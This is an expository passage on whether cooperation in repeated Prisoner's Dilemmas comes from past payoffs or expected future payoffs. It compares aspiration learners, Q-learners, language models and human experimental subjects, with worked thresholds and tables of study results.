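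In both learning models, each past action affects the player's current probability of cooperating. When every payoff counts as satisfactory, an action becomes more likely just because the player has taken it. The learning models also had their largest advantage in the Prisoner's Dilemma with new partners, where students hardly responded to one another. Horita and colleagues did not fit a model in which habits grow stronger regardless of payoffs, so their comparison cannot show whether students learned from payoffs or repeated their past actions out of habit.

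Different rules can also produce identical behaviour. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023), in *Direct reciprocity among humans*, note that two players who always cooperate may be following tit for tat or cooperating unconditionally. Two satisfied aspiration learners would look the same. Their responses to a defection could reveal the difference, so games with occasional mistakes are more informative. Rossetti and Hilbe find that existing theory predicts when people cooperate much better than it predicts which strategies they use in games without a known end.

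Another way to test a learning model is to let people play against it. Shachat and Swarthout (2002), in *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, had people play repeated games against computers that followed either a reinforcement rule or a related learning algorithm. The algorithms responded systematically when an opponent's play could be exploited, and were more sensitive to these opportunities than people were. A rule can therefore describe people's average choices reasonably well and still respond differently from a person when the opponent's behaviour changes.

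## Do machine learners cooperate because of past or expected payoffs?

Many machine learners need both past and expected payoffs to cooperate. Q-learning, one of the most widely used methods, learns only from payoffs already received, but it uses them to estimate later ones, and its cooperation usually lasts only if those later payoffs carry enough weight. Programs with an aspiration level can cooperate without estimating later payoffs. Language models often react to the record of past moves, but less consistently to what they are told about the future.

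### How Q-learning works

A Q-learner keeps a table of values, Q(s, a), each estimating the total payoff from taking action a in situation s and choosing well afterwards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the situation is usually what both players did in the last round, so the table has eight entries, one for each of the two actions in each of the four situations. Each round has four steps.

1. The learner looks up both actions in the current situation and takes the one with the higher value. With a small probability, ε, it explores by choosing at random.
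2. It receives a payoff and observes the new situation.
3. It finds the highest value in the new situation and multiplies it by the discount factor, γ.
4. It adds the result to the payoff and moves the old value part of the way towards this sum.

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [payoff + γ × highest Q in the new situation]

The learning rate, α, sets the step size. The discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and is the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff two rounds away has weight γ², and so on.

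Suppose that α is 0.1, γ is 0.9, and the learner values cooperating after mutual cooperation at 20 and defecting at less. Both players cooperate again and get 3 points each. The sum in brackets is 3 + 0.9 × 20 = 21, so the value of cooperating rises to 20.1. If they keep cooperating, it climbs towards 30, the discounted value of getting 3 points every round forever.

The table sets these terms beside those of an aspiration rule with a moving level.

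| Q-learning | Aspiration rule |
|---|---|
| Latest payoff | Latest payoff |
| A value for each action in each situation | One aspiration level |
| Learning rate α | Habituation rate h |
| γ × highest value in the new situation | No counterpart |
| Takes the action with the highest value | Keeps an action whose payoff reached the level |
| Random exploration | Trembles |

With γ = 0, a Q-value follows the same formula as an aspiration level. A Q-learner still behaves differently from a satisficer because it compares its actions with each other. It gives up a reliable payoff of 3 if it estimates that defecting will bring 4, whereas a satisficer doesn't if 3 meets its aspiration level.

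A Q-learner estimates future payoffs entirely from past ones. Like an aspiration learner, it would therefore not react to an announcement of the final round.

### When the future counts for enough

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derived conditions under which Q-learners keep cooperating. A pair of rules is stable if every action that the rules prescribe has a strictly higher long-run value than the alternative. In a game where cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, two cooperative rules can pass this test:

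- win-stay, lose-shift, if γ > c/(b − c)
- grim trigger, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation, if γ > c/b.

In the running game, b is 3 and c is 1, so the thresholds are 1/2 and 1/3. The next table shows where the threshold of 1/2 comes from, giving the value of each action after mutual cooperation when both players otherwise follow win-stay, lose-shift. A player who defects once gets 4 in that round, 1 in the next, and 3 in every later round.

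| Discount factor | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 29.2 |

Tit for tat fails the test at any discount factor γ. Against a tit-for-tat player, a learner does better by always cooperating if γ is above c/b and by always defecting if it is below.

Geng and colleagues also simulated pairs that initially favoured defection in every situation, with b = 5, c = 1, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.999. Exploration fell from 100% to 1% over time, and the pairs moved from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift. Grim trigger is fragile when learners explore, because one exploratory defection ends cooperation permanently. The discount factor γ was far above this game's threshold of 0.25, so the simulations show that learners can find the cooperative rule when the future matters a great deal, but the support for the threshold itself comes from the proof.

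These learners end up making the same moves as a player with a fixed aspiration level of 2, but for a different reason. They return to cooperation after mutual defection because their tables give cooperating the higher long-run value, whereas the aspiration player returns because 1 point is below its aspiration level. If γ fell below 1/2 in the running game, Q-learners would stop following this rule, but the aspiration player would continue because its choices don't depend on a discount factor.

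Geng and colleagues found one form of cooperation that does not depend on the discount factor. It arises when the learners have no record of the last round and both start with the same, sufficiently high values. While both favour cooperation, they seldom try defecting, so the value of defecting rises slowly. Once it exceeds the value of cooperating, both switch, get the low payoff from mutual defection, and quickly lower the value of defecting again. They therefore cooperate most of the time, as long as they explore with a probability below 1 − √(c/b), which is 42% in the running game.

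Geng and colleagues attribute this to insufficient exploration and biased estimates, since defecting would still give each learner a higher payoff. But it is close to the aspiration account, because the remembered value of cooperating acts as a standard that mutual defection fails to meet. It also depends on the two learners switching actions at the same time. Their identical starting values guarantee this in the mathematical model, but real learners might not do it.

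How the past and the future combine is clearest in a map of learning rates and discount factors that Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*. Two Q-learners explored 1% of the time in a game with payoffs of 1.2, 1, 0 and −0.2. The map has three regions:

- With a low learning rate and a high discount factor, cooperation is high.
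- With a low learning rate and a low discount factor, there is some cooperation.
- When the learners discard experience too quickly, or are too short-sighted for the learning rate they have, they always defect.

With a low learning rate, old payoffs keep their influence for longer. Cooperation is therefore highest when the learners give weight to both a long past and a long future. The benefit of cooperating in this game is six times its cost, twice the ratio in the running game, so the cooperative regions may well be smaller in harder games.

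Q-learners also respond to incentives in roughly the way people do. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas without a known end. The algorithms tended to cooperate less than people, especially when cooperation was risky or the incentives did not support it. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) summarises these experiments and adds that the chance of another round and the reward for cooperating affected both groups. With fixed partners, the algorithms mostly sustained cooperation through win-stay, lose-shift or a cycling rule that changes its action after good and bad rounds alike, while people hardly ever used either rule.

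### How chance helps Q-learners out of defection

Constant defection is also stable for Q-learners, whatever the discount factor. A high discount factor makes cooperation possible but does not explain how learners who start by defecting come to cooperate.

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, answered this for a close relative of Q-learning. In step 3, their learner uses the average value of its next action, allowing for exploration, instead of the highest value. They first removed chance from learning, so that values always changed by the expected amount. At best, 40–50% of random starting values then led to win-stay, lose-shift, and this required learning and exploration rates of about 0.1 or less.

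They then reintroduced chance by having the learners average their experience over batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds before each update, with a discount factor of 0.99, a learning rate of 0.3 and 10% exploration. The share of pairs using win-stay, lose-shift rose steadily to more than 80%. The shares using constant defection and grim trigger rose at first and then fell. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that random fluctuations dislodge learners from those two rules more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift.

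However, exploration makes cooperation less valuable because it causes accidental defections. By their formula, the lowest discount factor that supports win-stay, lose-shift in the running game is 0.5 without exploration and 0.62 with 10% exploration.

This resembles stochastic collusion, in which two Bush-Mosteller players reach cooperation through a lucky run of matching moves. In both cases, the expected changes alone leave many pairs short of cooperation, so those pairs need luck to reach it. Q-learners with large batches average out that luck, as do Bush-Mosteller players who learn slowly. Geng and colleagues calculated that the fluctuations are inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size.

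They illustrated the effect with a Stag Hunt that pays 4 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting on a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. When exploration is rare, the rates at which learners leave each outcome are roughly

- from defection to cooperation: e^(−B/(16α))
- from cooperation to defection: e^(−4B/α)

where B is the batch size. Both rates fall steeply as batches grow, but learners leave defection far more readily than cooperation. Halving the learning rate has the same effect as doubling the batch.

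Cooperation among Q-learners differs from stochastic collusion in two ways. First, Bush-Mosteller players with an aspiration level of 2 need luck only to make cooperation last, whereas Q-learners can remain in mutual defection until a fluctuation moves them out of it. Second, a Bush-Mosteller player learns a single probability of cooperating, while a Q-learner learns a response to each situation, including the response that restores cooperation after a mistake.

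The drawback is that Q-learners are slow. Barfuss and Meylahn's learners needed on the order of 100,000 rounds with batches and a million without them, while fast Bush-Mosteller players needed a few hundred.

### Programs that use aspirations by design

Computer scientists have also built aspiration levels into programs. *Nash Equilibrium or Nash Bargaining?* (Stimpson and Goodrich, 2003) adapts the rule of Karandikar and colleagues to games with any number of players and actions. Each player divides M units between a private goal and a group goal. A dissatisfied player picks its next division at random, and aspiration levels move 1% or 5% of the way towards the latest payoff each round.

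The payoffs are scaled so that everyone gets 1 if all contribute everything and 0 if nobody contributes. Aspirations started between 1.5 and 2, more than all players could earn at once. As aspirations fell, full cooperation was usually the first outcome that satisfied both players in a pair, and they stayed with it. The satisficers' average reward was close to 1 in simple two-player games and declined only gradually as the number of possible actions grew. Adding players reduced it more. With ten players and a moderate number of actions, the average approached the 0.5 that random choices would earn.

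Q-learners did much worse in the two-action version of the game. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.9, they usually settled on defection, and letting them see the previous round's moves made no significant difference.

Later work suggests two reasons. First, Stimpson and Goodrich drew the strength of the temptation to defect at random, and by Geng and colleagues' condition, win-stay, lose-shift would have been stable in fewer than half of the possible two-player games. Second, their runs lasted only 10,000 rounds, about a hundredth of what Barfuss and Meylahn's learners needed without batches. The satisficers also had an advantage because their designers chose to start them with high aspirations. The comparison shows that a suitable aspiration level can replace a long view of the future, but not that satisficing is better in general.

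Stimpson and Goodrich also proved that a satisficer facing permanent defectors will very probably learn to defect if its aspiration level starts high enough and moves slowly enough. It can fail to learn this if the level sinks so far that the satisficer accepts being exploited before it happens to try full defection. With 10 units to divide, the chance of learning full defection is, by their formula, at least 59% when the level moves 1% per round and more than 99.99% when it moves 0.1%. Learning takes about ten times as long at the slower rate.

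Crandall and colleagues (2018) used aspirations to choose among ready-made "expert" strategies instead of single actions. Their work with human partners also suggested that more than the learning rule affects cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos report that, in that work, letting the machine send pre-programmed messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation, bringing it to the level found between two people.

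Anwar and Georgalos followed this up with a language model, GPT-5.2, as the partner. Their 234 participants played repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Participants who played the model cooperated in 49% of rounds without communication and 84% when they could chat with it before the first round. The difference was present from the first round of each game, before the partners had earned anything in that game. Payoffs from the current game therefore cannot explain it, although experience of earlier games may have contributed.

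Another line of work replaces the aspiration level with a prediction of the partner's response. The learner in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* by Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) observes both players' actions but only its own reward. It predicts the partner's response to each of its actions and uses its own Q-values to estimate what the outcome is worth to the partner. One policy adds this estimate to the learner's own value, and the other subtracts it.

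Suppose that only the current round of the running game counts and the learner expects its partner to cooperate. Under the first policy, cooperating scores 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting scores 4 + 0 = 4, so the learner cooperates. Under the second, cooperating scores 3 − 3 = 0 and defecting scores 4 − 0 = 4, so it defects. A single learner that switched between the two policies according to its partner's behavior induced cooperation in standard learners that would otherwise have ended up defecting. This learner looks ahead more explicitly than a Q-learner, because it predicts a response instead of only storing what has followed its actions.

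### What language models see and what they are told

A language model's weights do not normally change between rounds of a repeated game. Information about earlier rounds and about how long the game will last both come from the prompt, so experimenters can change one and keep the other fixed.

Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, showed 21 small open models from seven families the same scripted records and told them either that this was the last round or that there was a 99% chance of another. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the prospect of another round raised cooperation only from 61% to 64%, and the effect varied widely between families. The prospect raised restraint in using a shared resource by 15 percentage points but made almost no difference on average in a public goods game.

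Another test used the public goods game to compare models that could see records of earlier games with models that could not. The table shows the average change in cooperation when the records were visible.

| Instruction | Trained on demonstrations | Further trained on preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Another round is likely | −16 points | −22 points |
| This is the last round | −16 points | −12 points |

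In the last round, keeping one's contribution always pays more, whatever happened earlier, so a player concerned only with future payoffs would ignore the record. These models responded to it on average, which is good evidence that the past influences them directly. The result is less firm for the last round, where the model families differed greatly. Hiding the records also shortened the prompt, which may have affected the models' choices.

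Models that see more history do not necessarily cooperate more. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the models could see. They told every model that another round was 99% likely. The models' cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma were as follows.

| Visible rounds | GPT-OSS-20B | Mistral-7B | Five other models |
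|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 82% | 3–54% |
| 1 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 97% | 100% |
| 10 | 23% | 96% | 100% |
| 80 | 21% | 85% | 100% |

The jump between the first two rows could occur whether the past or the future matters. A model that looks ahead should also defect when nobody can see the past, because its partner could not reward or punish its actions. The decline in the first two columns is more informative, since the visible past grew while the stated future stayed the same. Across four games, cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game.

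The content of the record mattered more than its length. In a trust game with 80 visible rounds, Liu, Li and colleagues replaced all but the two most recent with invented rounds of mutual cooperation, and cooperation recovered substantially.

A long record of defection tended to keep these models defecting instead of prompting them to try cooperation. They seem to react to remembered moves, whereas an aspiration learner reacts to payoffs that fall short of a standard.

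Thinking about the future can counteract a bad record. Liu, Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. When the model could see 80 past rounds, training raised its cooperation in that game from 50% to almost 100%. Cooperation also rose in three games it was not trained on. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead.

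Experiments that vary the stated horizon have produced conflicting results. Anwar and Georgalos cite earlier studies in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hardly responded to the chance of another round. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, likewise found that cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma barely changed when that chance varied between 70% and 90%, or when the models saw two, three or four past rounds.

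That does not rule out forward-looking behaviour. With their payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, grim trigger can sustain cooperation whenever the chance of another round is above 50%, so a player who looks ahead need not respond to changes above that level. Nearly all the models defected in single-round games, but in repeated games they obtained 59% of the possible gains from cooperation, averaged over four games. However, repetition introduces both past payoffs and expected future ones, so this comparison cannot show which of them led the models to cooperate.

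Varying the horizon more widely has clearer effects, at least for some models. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), where agents help one another and gossip about those who do not, most models cooperated more as the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.99, especially those designed for reasoning. Similarly, in *SODE* (2026), emphasising the long run kept a reasoning model's cooperation with a generous partner high and stable but hardly affected a model trained only to follow instructions. Reasoning does not guarantee this response, though. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's model always cooperated in games with a 75% chance of ending after each round, and mentioned the time horizon in only 30% of its explanations.

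Fixed partners should encourage cooperation under either account, since only a partner who stays can respond later to what a player does now. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated more with fixed opponents, but the language models cooperated slightly less. Tewolde and colleagues found the expected pattern with a different and mostly more capable set of models. These models achieved 59% of the possible gains with fixed partners but 32% or less when partners changed every round, even though they could see what each new partner had done before.

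## How does this account compare with the shadow of the future?

People respond to the shadow of the future, but they mostly learn to do so from past games. In experiments on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperate more when another round is more likely, and they stop cooperating near a known last round. An aspiration learner that adjusts single moves would show neither reaction. But both reactions grow with experience, and noisy payoffs can keep people from learning to cooperate even when the average payoffs stay the same.

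### When the future makes cooperation worthwhile

Suppose that two forward-looking players both use grim trigger, so that a single defection makes them defect forever. No other rule punishes defection more heavily. Let γ again be the discount factor, here the chance that another round follows. A player who keeps cooperating expects a total of

R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ)

A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round, which gives

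T + γP/(1 − γ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if R ≥ (1 − γ)T + γP, or

γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

In the running game, the threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3, the same as for Q-learners that use grim trigger. With a 50% chance of another round, cooperating is worth 6 points and defecting 5. With a 25% chance, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting 4.33.

When a partner punishes defection more mildly, the chance of another round must be higher to deter it. Against a win-stay, lose-shift (Pavlov) partner, which retaliates for only one round, the threshold rises to 1/2. Hauert and Stenull give the general threshold as (T − R)/(R − P), which the chance of another round must exceed for Pavlov to withstand other strategies in an evolving population. Although a Pavlov player never considers the future, the chance of another round determines whether its partner would gain by exploiting it.

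### Too many possible outcomes

Meeting the condition does not guarantee cooperation, because constant defection remains an equilibrium at any discount factor.

Many other patterns are possible. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs that the game can produce, as long as each player gets at least the maximin, using only threats they would be willing to carry out. In the running game, for example, X could exploit Y in every second round while both cooperate in the other rounds. X would average 3.5 points and Y 1.5, and Y would accept this because refusing would lead to mutual defection and 1 point a round.

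The theorem therefore identifies the outcomes that can last but doesn't predict which of them will arise. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called this "an embarrassment of riches".

One way to narrow the choice is to ask how much a player must trust its partner. Suppose the partner will either use grim trigger or always defect. In the running game, grim trigger is then the better choice if the partner uses it with a probability of at least

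(1 − γ)/(2γ)

The required probability is 1/2 when γ, the chance of another round, is 50%, and 1/6 when it is 75%. Economists call cooperation risk dominant if it is the better choice against a partner equally likely to cooperate or defect. In the running game, this requires γ to be at least 1/2. Unlike the threshold of 1/3, this one depends on S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector.

### Where the predictions differ

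The aspiration rule has no discount factor, so two players with an aspiration level of 2 can keep cooperating even if another round is unlikely and each could gain a point by defecting. Chance and the learning rate determine when they start cooperating. If another round is unlikely, though, the game may end before they learn to cooperate.

The aspiration account also makes a more specific prediction than the folk theorem: if the aspiration level is fixed between 1 and 3, only mutual cooperation can last. But this prediction depends on knowing the aspiration level, which researchers usually have to assume or fit to the data.

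The table shows how each kind of player should react to four changes in the game.

| Change | Forward-looking players | Aspiration learners |
|---|---|---|
| Another round becomes more likely, with the same history | Cooperate more if the chance passes the threshold | No change |
| Players know which round is last | Defect in that round and, if they reason fully, in all earlier ones | No change |
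| Players do not know each other's payoffs | Cannot tell whether the partner has a reason to cooperate | No change |
| Payoffs become noisier, with the same mean | No change if they can see each other's moves and do not mind risk | Find it harder to settle into cooperation |

The evidence on the third change comes mainly from minimal social situations, where players faced no temptation to defect. Experiments on the other three changes used the Prisoner's Dilemma.

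### Changing the chance of another round

A higher chance of another round also makes games longer, which gives aspiration learners more time to learn. To separate the two effects, Dal Bó compared open-ended games with games of known length in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005). In half of the sessions, a die roll after each round determined whether the game continued, with a chance of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, games lasted one, two or four rounds, matching the average lengths of the open-ended games. The 390 students never met the same partner in two games.

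The table shows how often they cooperated from the fourth game of each condition onwards. The last two columns compare the final round of the fixed-length games with the same round of the open-ended ones.

| Expected rounds | First round, open end | First round, known end | Round 2 or 4, open end | Round 2 or 4, known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% | | |
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 26% | 7% |
| 4 | 46% | 35% | 35% | 11% |

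Students cooperated more when the end of the game was open than when it was fixed, with the same expected length. They did so even in the first round, before they had earned anything with that partner.

Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs, for which mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium only above discount-factor thresholds of 0.54 and 0.45, respectively. A 50% chance of another round is therefore high enough only for the second set. At that chance, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and 19% with the second. At a 75% chance, which is above both thresholds, the figures were 21% and 26%. An aspiration learner might react to the difference in payoffs, but it would have no reason to react so much more strongly at a 50% chance of another round than at 75%.

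The effect of the shadow of the future on cooperation depends heavily on experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 experiments with 2,415 participants and estimated how often people would cooperate in the first round of games with payoffs equivalent to the running game's.

| Game | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
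| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Raising the chance of another round from 10.5% to 89.5% adds only about 13 percentage points to the cooperation rate in the first game, but 61 by the fifteenth. People knew the chance from the start, so the effect must have grown largely because of what happened to them in earlier games. Not all of the experiments lasted 15 games, but they all reached the seventh, and the effect had already tripled by then.

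This also explains why early experiments found only a weak effect. In a 1978 experiment with equivalent payoffs, people played only one repeated game in each condition, and cooperation rose from 19% to 36% over the same range.

The theoretical thresholds predict behaviour only roughly. In the seventh game, people cooperated in 14% of first rounds when cooperation could not be an equilibrium and in 49% when it could. They cooperated in 56% when it was also risk dominant, which means many people still defected under favourable conditions.

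In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, an earlier experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette, each person played between 23 and 77 games. Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels. This decline fits the forward-looking account, but aspiration learners who changed partners after every short game would probably also struggle to keep cooperating.

### Playing with a known end

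When people know which round is last, they behave neither like perfect reasoners nor like aspiration learners. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) had students play 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds, changing partners after each game. In one version, a player earned 63 for defecting against a cooperator, 51 for mutual cooperation, 39 for mutual defection and 22 for cooperating alone. Another version made cooperation harder by raising the first payoff to 87 and lowering the last to 5.

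In the easier eight-round games, first-round cooperation rose from 80% in the first 15 games to 88% in the later ones, while last-round cooperation fell from 9% to 3%. Cooperation fell sharply by the end of each game and returned at the start of the next. A Bush-Mosteller player could not do this, because it has a single probability of cooperating and does not keep track of the round.

More and more students behaved as if they planned to cooperate up to a certain round, as long as their partner did too, and to defect from then on. In the easier eight-round games, the share of play that fitted such a plan rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last. The best reply to a partner who plans to defect from round 7 is to defect from round 6. Pairs that got past the first round gradually stopped cooperating earlier, by about one round for every ten games. The students seem to have learned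 very slowly from experience what a perfect reasoner would have worked out in advance. When Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated 1,000 games, first-round cooperation in this version could remain above 80%. In the other three versions, it soon dropped below 10%.

A longer game could encourage cooperation because people find it hard to reason back through many rounds, or because they have more to gain from cooperating. Embrey and colleagues compared a four-round game with an eight-round game, which is harder to reason through, and chose payoffs so that cooperating in either required a player to be about 41% sure that the partner would cooperate conditionally. First-round cooperation was similar in the two games, mostly between 40% and 60%, so the gains from cooperation seem to matter more than the difficulty of the reasoning.

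A known end can become almost irrelevant when players can react quickly. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) let people change their moves at any moment during a 60-second game. In most cases, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%, but it was less than half as high when the game was divided into eight rounds. One explanation is that a defector gains very little before the partner retaliates. But moving freely also gives people more opportunities to learn from their payoffs, so this result does not separate the two accounts.

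### Adding noise to the payoffs

In *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games*, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (2006) tested whether the payoffs people actually receive matter when their information and average payoffs stay the same. Their 198 participants played 20 games of ten rounds, with a new partner for each game. One group earned 17.5, 10.5, 7.5 or 0.5 cents a round. Another group had the same numbers as percentage chances of winning a dollar, so mutual cooperation gave each player a 10.5% chance. A third group was paid like the first but also saw the results of lotteries that did not affect their pay. Everyone could see what their partner had done.

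| Payoffs | First-round cooperation, first game | First-round cooperation, last game |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 61% | 93% |
| Certain, with irrelevant lotteries | 61% | 92% |
| Decided by lottery | 40% | 48% |

The group paid by lottery hardly learned to cooperate. It also cooperated less at the start, before any lottery had taken place, but the difference in learning remained when Bereby-Meyer and Roth compared sessions that started with the same level of cooperation.

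Dislike of risk does not explain the result well. In a separate experiment, 172 people met a new partner every round, so they had to learn to defect. Cooperation fell to about 10% within 20 rounds when payoffs were certain, but took 180 rounds to fall that far when payoffs were lotteries. If the noise from the lotteries made cooperation less attractive, it should have reduced cooperation here too, but it instead slowed whatever people were learning.

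This is good evidence that past payoffs influence people directly, but the players did not behave like strict satisficers. After mutual cooperation, players lost the lottery 89.5% of the time, yet they cooperated again after 68% of those losses, compared with 83% of wins. A win-stay, lose-shift player that counted only a win as satisfactory would have defected after every loss. The partner's move had a larger effect than the lottery. Players also took account of the known end. Even with lottery payoffs, cooperation in the tenth round fell from 40% in the first game to 10% in the last.

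### Learning whole strategies

Defenders of the backward-looking account can reply that people learn from past payoffs which strategy to use for a whole game, not just which move to make. Izquierdo and colleagues report that most reinforcement models fitted to experiments wrongly predicted that people would not learn to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2001, Ido Erev and Alvin Roth traced this failure to the assumption that players learn only which single moves to make. Learners who can also choose strategies such as tit for tat can learn to cooperate.

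Suppose a player in the running game chooses between tit for tat and permanent defection before each ten-round game. Its total payoffs are as follows.

| Own strategy | Partner uses tit for tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 13 | 10 |

In long games, tit for tat earns more on average than defection if more than one partner in 18 uses it. In games of one round, it always earns a point less. A player who simply repeats whichever strategy has paid better will therefore tend to cooperate in long games and defect in short ones, without thinking about the future.

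Learning of this kind could explain why the chance of another round matters much more in the fifteenth game than in the first. It cannot explain the 13-point effect in the first game, unless people learned to respond to the future before they entered the laboratory. Dal Bó thinks something like this happens. People learn early in life that their behaviour affects how others will treat them later, and they rarely deal with anyone under a known deadline.

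This reply keeps a role for past payoffs but abandons much of the original theory. A learner of whole strategies must observe its partner's moves to follow tit for tat, and it can start cooperating without an aspiration level or dissatisfaction with mutual defection. In the treatments that Dal Bó and Fréchette reviewed, most people used permanent defection, grim trigger or tit for tat. Win-stay, lose-shift, the rule closest to the aspiration account, was never common.

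A later model, from Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, combines learning between games with simple reactions within them. It assumes that experience and the details of the game affect only how a person plays the first round. After that, each move depends on the outcome of the previous round. The model predicted cooperation in data it had not been fitted to at least as well as models with more parameters and machine-learning methods that were harder to interpret.

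### The past as evidence about the future

Defenders of the forward-looking account can reply that people learn from past games what to expect from future partners. In the running example, where another round is 75% likely, a player should cooperate if it thinks that at least one partner in six uses grim trigger and the rest always defect. After meeting several defectors, the player may lower its estimate below one in six and start defecting, even though it still considers only future payoffs.

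The pooled experiments support this. People were 12 percentage points more likely to begin a game by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though they were usually facing someone new.

People's reaction to the length of the previous game is harder to explain. They were about six percentage points more likely to cooperate after a game of 15 rounds than after one of five. When the chance of another round is known and fixed, the length of one game doesn't help predict the length of the next. Most participants in one experiment could state the average length correctly (71% of them when the chance was 50%, and 56% when it was 75%). Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that the effect comes either from the minority who misjudged the length or from people revising how valuable they think cooperation is. The second explanation is close to learning whole strategies from their payoffs, because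 two cooperators gain more from a long game.

The noise experiment also limits how much beliefs about partners can explain. The group paid by lottery and the group that saw irrelevant lotteries had the same information, but only the second learned to cooperate. If people had used past games only as evidence about their partners, the two groups should have learned to cooperate roughly equally well.

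People also differ in how well they respond to incentives. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, where people played against robots, cognitive differences predicted how close they came to the best strategy and how many errors they made. Other personal differences predicted a lasting bias towards cooperation.

Sociologists who study trust use the same two phrases for a slightly different distinction. For them, the shadow of the past means learning from earlier dealings how reliable a partner is. The shadow of the future means having some control over the partner through the chance to reward or punish them later. Both help a person judge what the partner will do next, a judgement that an aspiration learner does not make.
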